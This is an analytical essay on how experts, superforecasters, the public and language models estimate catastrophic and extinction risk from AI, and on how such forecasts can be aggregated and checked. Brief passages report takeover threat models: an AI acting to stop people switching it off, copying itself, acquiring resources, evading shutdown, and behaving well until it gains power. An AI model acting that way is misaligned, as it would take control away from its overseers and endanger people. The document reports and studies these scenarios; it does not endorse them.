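The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts several times a year, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public, so superforecasters are not sceptical about every kind of AI disaster. Superforecasters and experts most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

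The institute asked for two conditional forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. One assumed slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The other assumed rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by that year. The table gives the experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI.

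| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute divided each expert's figure for AI by their figure for all causes, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. The shares therefore depend partly on how the experts classified overlapping cases, such as an engineered plague.

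Part of the fivefold difference between the columns could come from other conditions that might accompany rapid AI progress, such as companies racing each other and governments failing to regulate them. Speeding up AI therefore wouldn't necessarily multiply the danger by five.

To get a single forecast from the table, a reader has to supply the probability of rapid progress. A reader who puts it at 20%, and otherwise expects slow progress, would get 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% by 2100. At 60%, the forecast would be 6.8%.

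### A forecast about other forecasters

The institute asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that rapid progress was the scenario closest to reality. Their forecast was 23%. The institute's report at the panel's launch presented this prediction of other people's opinions as the probability that the rapid scenario would happen by 2030.

The institute uses questions like this because nobody can measure objectively which scenario has come true. It lets the panel's later judgement stand as the outcome. The trouble is that an expected share of 23% fits very different beliefs:

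- An expert may be certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid while the rest choose something slower. For him, the chance that most of the panel will call it rapid is zero.
- Another may think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. For her, the chance is 23%.
- A third may see a 46% chance that the panel will split evenly and a 54% chance that nobody will choose rapid. The expected share is again 23%, because 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23, but the chance that at least half the panel will choose it is 46%.

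After readers objected, the institute corrected its report. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording, which says the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect the table above, because the panel gave those figures as probabilities of deaths on a stated scale, but it does make 23% unsuitable for combining the two columns.

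### Two expert panels that seem to disagree

The panel's results are hard to reconcile with those of the Delphi study. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller harm event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2031. If they meant 25% on the assumption that it happens by 2050, the overall chance is only about 15% (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030, from weapons and cyberattacks alone. They appear to have thought a far worse event about as likely as the smaller one, even though they allowed slightly less time and counted only some of the possible causes.

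Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Delphi experts had to assume that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, and they could count a collapse of infrastructure across several countries or the permanent loss of democracy as a catastrophe. The people who rated weapons and cyberattacks were specialists in that danger. Saeri and colleagues also reported the mean answer, which a few very worried experts can pull far above the median, the figure the institute uses. The two panels may disagree less than their headline figures suggest, but finding out how much less would require the individual answers to a shared question.

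### Who answers

Different groups have answered almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment, so comparing their answers shows how much the result depends on who is asked. In February 2026, organisers surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk before a summit on the subject. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

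These people have studied the arguments more closely than most AI researchers have, and some of them probably know facts that the others don't. Like Ord, they also chose to study the danger. The survey shows what the people who lead work on AI safety believe, which helps explain their decisions, but not what an equally well-informed person who started out unconvinced would believe. Even with a median answer of 25%, the respondents may hold very different views of the future, since half of them gave that figure or less, and most of that half presumably think humanity will keep control.

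*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher figures from an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' question by adding words about AI development continuing unimpeded and asking people to choose from a set of ranges. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers did. All of these differences probably matter, but the most obvious is that people who choose to attend an event about extinction are more likely to fear it.

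Selection can be even stronger in interviews. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, released conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to the toss of a coin, while DeepMind's Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that safety staff were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold such views and of why they do, but they can't show how common the views are inside the companies.

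Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked AI Impacts' general question of 241 language models from 33 developers, running each model five times at each of its settings for reasoning length. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

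This close agreement is less remarkable than it would be among independent experts, because developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes news reports of the surveys, and then adjust their answers in similar ways. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Longer reasoning hardly changed the central estimate. Estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk concludes that his results fit the idea that more capable models may have some information about their own abilities, but do not show it to be true. He adds that newer models may agree more closely simply because they share more training data.

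The study does show that someone who asks a chatbot about the danger is likely to read a moderate figure, which differs little between products. Experts' answers range from 0% to 100%, but that person could easily conclude that the experts agree.

| Who answered | When | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | not given for this version alone | 10% | 18.3% |
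| AI safety leaders, for an outcome by 2100 | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, with an altered question | before the event | not given | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The gap between the researchers and the safety leaders is too large to be due to chance. A newspaper could accurately report a median of 10% or 25%, depending on which group it called "AI experts".

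### Combining the answers

Even when everyone agrees on whom to ask and what to ask them, the organisers still have to choose an average. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five:

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 17.2%

Some forecasters prefer to average the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance, for example, gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The odds for the five experts are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives their geometric mean:

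(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.046

We convert this back to a probability by dividing it by one plus itself, which gives 0.046/1.046, or about 4%. The same five opinions therefore produce forecasts of 4%, 5% and 17%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss is 50,000 deaths using the median and 172,000 using the mean.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each average responds to.

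| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| The most worried expert says 99% instead of 60% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| The least worried expert says 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.8% |

The median stays the same when the highest or lowest answers become more extreme. That protects it from jokes, typing errors and deliberate exaggeration, but it also means that a real discovery by the most worried expert would not affect it. The mean responds strongly to high answers and hardly at all to low ones, so a sceptic with excellent reasons for saying 0.001% has hardly any more influence on it than one who says 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds does reflect the difference between those two answers, but a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero, and at least one researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave 0%. Another gave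 100%, which has infinite odds, so the organisers could not use this method without first altering some of the answers.

The best average depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the right model of the world and we have no idea which, each has a one in five chance of being right, and the mean of their answers is the correct probability. Disagreements about AI are often of this kind, because people differ on basic questions such as whether engineers can control a system's goals. If the experts instead share a model but have each seen different evidence, averaging the odds makes more sense, because evidence multiplies odds. A reader who doesn't know which case applies can at least check that two surveys use the same average before comparing them, and look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

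None of these averages removes an error that the experts share. Adding people makes individual mistakes cancel out, but only if the mistakes are unrelated. When the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r (0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical), the mean of n answers is only as reliable as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an invented correlation of 0.8, the 241 language models give 241/193, or about 1.2, independent answers. Researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same papers must also share some errors. With a much lower correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 people who answered AI Impacts' question in 2023 would count as about five independent experts, and asking another ten thousand of their colleagues would leave the figure at about five. Adding a few people who had learned about the danger in some other way, such as engineers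 who investigate industrial accidents, would raise it more.

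## Checking forecasts against what happened

Surveys show what people believe, but averaging their answers can't show whether they are right. Someone has to compare the forecasts with what happened. Nobody can yet do this for a forecast about 2100, but researchers have checked the same people's forecasts for nearer dates, and some older warnings can be checked because their deadlines have passed.

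### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war or climate change. Karger, the institute's research director, explained how the tournament worked in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

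The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Everyone estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

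For the shorter-term questions, the institute set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people the best expected result when they state what they really believe. One common rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, expects this penalty:

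0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

If she says 10% instead, her expected penalty rises to 0.17, and if she says 50% it rises to 0.25.

A small payment in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the long-term questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and gave no reward for their own forecasts. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. That experiment used questions whose answers were soon known, so it is only indirect evidence about 2100. The institute also paid prizes to participants whose explanations their teammates voted most useful.

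The medians for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the danger named in that row.

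| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

In the last row, the two groups gave almost the same answer about natural disasters, for which astronomers and geologists have long records, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. The groups disagreed about the risks that have no such record.

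Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their estimates were low, but both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential catastrophes.

### Why the two sides didn't persuade each other

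During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this change, because the news may have affected people's views. The comparison is also uncertain because many people left early, including 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the institute's announcement.

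Participants with high estimates argued that AI had many ways to kill people, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They said an AI might act first to stop people from switching it off, or use up resources that humans need to survive. They also expected people to hand AI control of critical systems because it would run them much more efficiently.

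Participants with low estimates thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources reaching them. They expected humans to fight back, and AI to help defenders as well as attackers. They also expected people to see the danger of giving AI control of critical systems and refuse to do it. Finally, they pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record.

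The point about remote places applies only to extinction. This may partly explain why the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI, but less than six times for an AI catastrophe.

The discussions varied in quality. Karger recalls experts who based their figures on Toby Ord's book, and superforecasters who asked why they should trust one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small share of the participants. McCluskey wrote, in an account that Scott Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten, that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, but the organisers encouraged people to cover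 many questions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. Ideal reasoners would have learned from one another during four months of discussion, but people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

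The first finding has another possible explanation. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems much more powerful than those of 2022 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and high ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain that way. It suggests that some worried participants did not understand how unusual their views were, though it doesn't show that those views were wrong.

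Participants who gave high probabilities of an AI catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities of biological and nuclear disasters. They may have believed that the world is generally fragile, a view that arguments about computers would do little to change. They may also have thought that AI would make the other disasters more likely.

### A second attempt with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time choosing people because they disagreed about AI risk. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which has long given priority to AI risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The institute reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median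 concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups were forecasting an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median for 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

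The groups agreed on much more than their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The institute also asked whether at least one of a wider set of harms would occur in the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

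Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045; the median sceptic expected this by 2450. But the thousand-year question used a different list of harms as well as a longer horizon, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from each change. A sceptic's 30% could mostly reflect the chance of a future in which people survive but are miserable.

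The sceptics did not find their own forecasts reassuring. One described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes".

The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

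The sceptics' answers show why the effect was so small. They gave about a 1% chance that testers would find these abilities, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so the opposite finding could lower hers only to about 0.09%:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

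The sceptics thought there was a 99% chance that the answer would barely change their estimate. A surprising answer would raise it tenfold, but it would still be far below 20%.

The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments and wanted real-world evidence of AI seeking power or helping to create lethal technology. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals its developers intended. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, but it did not show that an AI can survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

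### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated progress in AI.

The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). The last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

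| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so it favours the experts by that factor. All four results probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than either group expected, so they should count for much less than four independent successes. If they were independent, their factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

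The superforecasters did better on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

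In both groups, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but they did not beat the trend. Participants far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

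The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no nuclear attack will score well in most years and fail in any year when an attack happens. The success of such rules is a reason to start from base rates and trends, but it does not rule out unusual events.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so trusting the most accurate participants would not settle the argument about 2100. Karger had expected an unclear result. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, he found that their forecasts for the next few years were very similar, so these questions could not distinguish the two groups.

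The superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI explains only part of their lower estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even then, the experts' figure was six times as high. The remaining gap reflects a disagreement about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and test scores in mathematics provide little evidence on either question.

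### How little a quiet century would prove

Suppose that 2100 arrives and AI has not caused human extinction. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the two:

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.03

Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would now give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance. Alexander makes the same point in words, that survival would not reveal who had been right. If AI did cause extinction, the evidence would be stronger:

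0.03 / 0.0038 = 7.9

Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of about 8, but under the tournament's definition at most 4,999 people would be left to check the forecasts. A lower threshold helps a little. If no AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, that would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9787/0.88, or 1.11.

The scoring rule described earlier is just as insensitive. If extinction does not happen, a forecast of 3% receives a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% about 0.00001. A reward based on so small a difference would not make people think harder.

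Testers would need many independent questions of the same kind. If one forecast gave each event a 3% chance and another gave it 0.38%, about 112 questions would have to end without the event before the evidence favoured the lower forecast by 20 to 1. Insurers see enough house fires to run such a test, but a forecast about the whole twenty-first century can be checked only once. Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) named slow feedback about accuracy and the lack of good short-term substitutes as obstacles to forecasting in this field.

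Without feedback, people can also give very different answers to the same question and not notice a problem. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

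The second figure may not be better. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and picked whatever number seemed to express this. The researchers had not tried this with experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and had mostly thought about the subject before. Until someone does, the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1% does not deserve much weight.

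As a remedy, Karger suggests practising on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Researchers can find out which way of asking about these events produces the most accurate answers, then use it to ask about AI. This could correct a general difficulty with small numbers, but it can't supply the missing knowledge about AI.

### Three older warnings

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists in New York that unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have them within six years at most. In that case, he said, some of the bombs would go off within ten years, which could happen through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty and argued that any sane person would prefer the risks of disarmament.

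Much of what Snow feared came about. China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing weapons above ground, but the arms race went on, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 20,000 warheads in 1960 to nearly 40,000 in 1970. Yet no nuclear bomb exploded outside a test, so Snow was wrong to call the disaster certain.

The danger may still have been substantial. Suppose three forecasters had put the chance of a nuclear explosion that decade at 99%, 50% and 10%. They would have given a decade without one probabilities of 1%, 50% and 90%. The outcome therefore favours the third forecaster over the first by 90 to 1, but over the second by less than 2 to 1. John F. Kennedy, US president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later put the chance of war in those weeks at between one in three and even, according to his adviser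 Theodore Sorensen. The absence of a nuclear explosion that decade is compatible with an estimate of that size.

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, made two forecasts that people often confuse. One, in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. People sometimes retell this as a 50% chance of human extinction, but civilisation could collapse and leave many survivors. If the danger is spread evenly over the period, even odds of surviving to 2100 imply an 85% chance of surviving to 2026. Civilisation's survival to 2026 therefore favours a forecast of no danger over Rees's by a factor of only 1.18.

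Rees's other forecast had a much earlier deadline. He bet that bioterrorism or a mistake involving biology would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. He wrote that he hoped to lose but did not expect to, so he must have put the chance above 50%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people exaggerate such dangers, took the other side for $400.

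Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties in 2020, but the bet also depends on the cause. Pinker won if the virus passed to humans from animals in the wild or at a market, but Rees has a strong claim if it escaped from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies have not agreed which happened, so even a forecast with a date, a threshold and money at stake has proved hard to settle. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe could be hard to settle for the same reason. If terrorists released an engineered virus after asking a chatbot for help, investigators would have to decide whether AI had caused the deaths, and they might never recover the conversation.

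In October 2012, Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, warned business executives in New York of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating the water supply of major cities and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said such an attack could kill people and paralyse the nation. He was also asking for a law to secure critical infrastructure, after the Senate had blocked one that August.

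Panetta gave no date or probability, but a reader can test more specific versions of his claim. No attack on that scale struck the United States in the fourteen years to October 2026. The table shows how likely fourteen years without such an attack would be at different yearly probabilities.

| Chance of such an attack each year | Chance of fourteen years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 5% | 49% |
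| 20% | 4% |

Anyone who thought in 2012 that the attack was about 20% likely each year should have changed their mind by now. Someone who said 5% has little reason to. Even so, 5% a year amounts to an even chance over fourteen years, which most listeners would have found alarming. The years without an attack are also weaker evidence about the future if AI agents make such attacks easier than they were for most of that time.

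Smaller attacks provide some further evidence about Panetta's forecast. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. In May 2021 criminals forced the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States to shut it for several days. These cases show Panetta was right about which systems attackers could disrupt. They also suggest he may have overestimated the damage, since even state-backed hackers with a strong motive caused a blackout of only a few hours. The Ukrainian blackout is weaker evidence about America, where grids rely more on automatic controls and engineers might take longer to restore power by hand.

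### When people acted on the warning

People who defend a warning that did not come true often say that it worked, because it led others to prevent the disaster. They may be right, but the absence of a disaster can't show that they are.

In an invented example, a worried forecaster gives a catastrophe a 30% chance if nobody acts and a 10% chance if governments introduce safeguards. A sceptic gives it 1% in either case. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of 0.99/0.70, or 1.41. If governments act and nothing happens, the factor is 0.99/0.90, or 1.10. The test is much weaker when governments act, so the worried forecaster loses very little credibility. But she doesn't gain any, because the sceptic was more confident that nothing would happen.

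To judge whether Snow was right, we have to look at why the disaster didn't happen. Four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident years later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The accident shows how few safeguards remained, so it supports Snow's fear of accidents much more strongly than a decade without a disaster counts against it.

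It is harder to argue that Snow's warning prevented the disaster. The 1963 agreement restricted tests, which would not have stopped a bomb from exploding in a plane crash. Other measures were more relevant. The United States fitted electronic locks to many of its weapons, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in response to the Cuban crisis, and American bombers stopped routinely flying with nuclear weapons in response to another crash in 1968. Whatever part Snow's speech played, people did reduce the danger, so we cannot tell from the quiet decade what would have happened without their efforts.

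Panetta's case is different because he did not get the law he wanted. The Senate blocked the bill again in November 2012. Even so, President Obama ordered officials to draw up voluntary standards the next year, and many companies spent more on security. But anyone who argued in 2012 that catastrophe was likely without that particular law has to explain why none happened in the next fourteen years, even though the law never passed.

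Forecasters can make such arguments easier to judge by giving two probabilities in advance, one if people act and one if they don't. The experts in the Delphi study did this when they estimated each AI risk with and without new efforts to reduce it. Only one of those conditions can come true, so at most one of the two forecasts can be tested.

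## How a danger can be grave and still not be expected

When a forecaster gives two probabilities, one if people respond to a danger and one if they don't, the gap between them shows how she can take the danger seriously without expecting the disaster. Suppose an analyst sees an 80% chance that by 2040 criminals will have AI that can write a digital weapon able to shut down hospitals across a continent. If they have it, she sees a 30% chance that some group will use it on that scale. If nobody responds, the chance of catastrophe is:

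0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24%

She does expect hospitals, software companies and governments to respond, and she gives their defences a 5% chance of failing:

0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The 24% measures the danger if the defences fail, and the 1.2% is her overall probability that the attack succeeds. She can ask for a large hospital security budget and also say that she doesn't expect the attack to succeed. The two figures differ only because she gives the defences a 5% chance of failing. If that chance were 50%, her overall probability would be 12%.

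### Four reasons for doubt

Some people doubt that anyone, or any AI, will start the disaster. In March 2013 Clapper told senators that Russia and China were unlikely to launch a devastating cyber attack on the United States outside a military conflict or crisis, and that most other attackers lacked the skill. LeCun similarly argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, in AI or otherwise. In the hospital example, someone with this view would lower the 30%. Clapper's point about Russia and China would no longer hold if a war began, so his forecast also needs an estimate of how likely a war is. LeCun's argument would weaken if AI agents regularly tried to gain power while working on harmless tasks.

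Others expect people to prevent the disaster. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected humans to fight back and to keep AI away from critical systems, and the Delphi experts lowered their estimates when they assumed new efforts to reduce the risk. Someone who relies on safeguards should be able to name them and say whether they exist yet. The best test of a safeguard is how it has performed against real attackers, since it may do well in an exercise that its designers wrote.

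A doubter may also think that the disaster will come after the period the forecast covers. The Brookings article took this view of existential catastrophe, and many of the sceptics who debated AI risk in 2023 gave much higher probabilities for a wider set of harms over a thousand years. The analyst who gave 80% for 2040 might give only 5% for 2030. Asking the doubter about later dates can show whether timing is the reason. If the answer is 0.1% for 2030, 2100 and the year 3000, something else explains the doubt.

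Finally, some people think a catastrophe is unlikely because they expect lesser harms instead. Clapper expected a constant barrage of smaller attacks, not a "Cyber Armageddon". This reason needs the most support, because small attacks don't rule out a large one. People who give it have to explain what would stop a small attack from growing, as when Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand in 2015. If losses from the worst attacks keep rising, that explanation probably no longer holds.

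Many people hold several of these views at once, and one event can undermine more than one of them. A war, for example, would give skilled attackers a motive and occupy the engineers who would otherwise repair the damage.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reject base rates for extinction by AI, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Both technologies changed societies enormously while people stayed in charge of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that people will let AI systems acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe.

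Their main reason is that inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it take different amounts of time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was too late to help. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experiences like this, together with regulation, will keep people cautious about letting AI make important decisions.

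Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer to the fear that an AI will pursue the wrong goal. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as it can. They reply that a system which took orders so literally would fail much earlier. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A more capable system might behave well until it had gained power. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

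They would put the main defences against misuse outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to the model whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, but an email filter can still catch a criminal's message and a browser can still block the fraudulent website. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials. They also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit the damage from a shock and keep functioning. Such investments include early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI.

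They expect AI to worsen existing social problems, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, rather than cause a catastrophe. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are still extremely serious.

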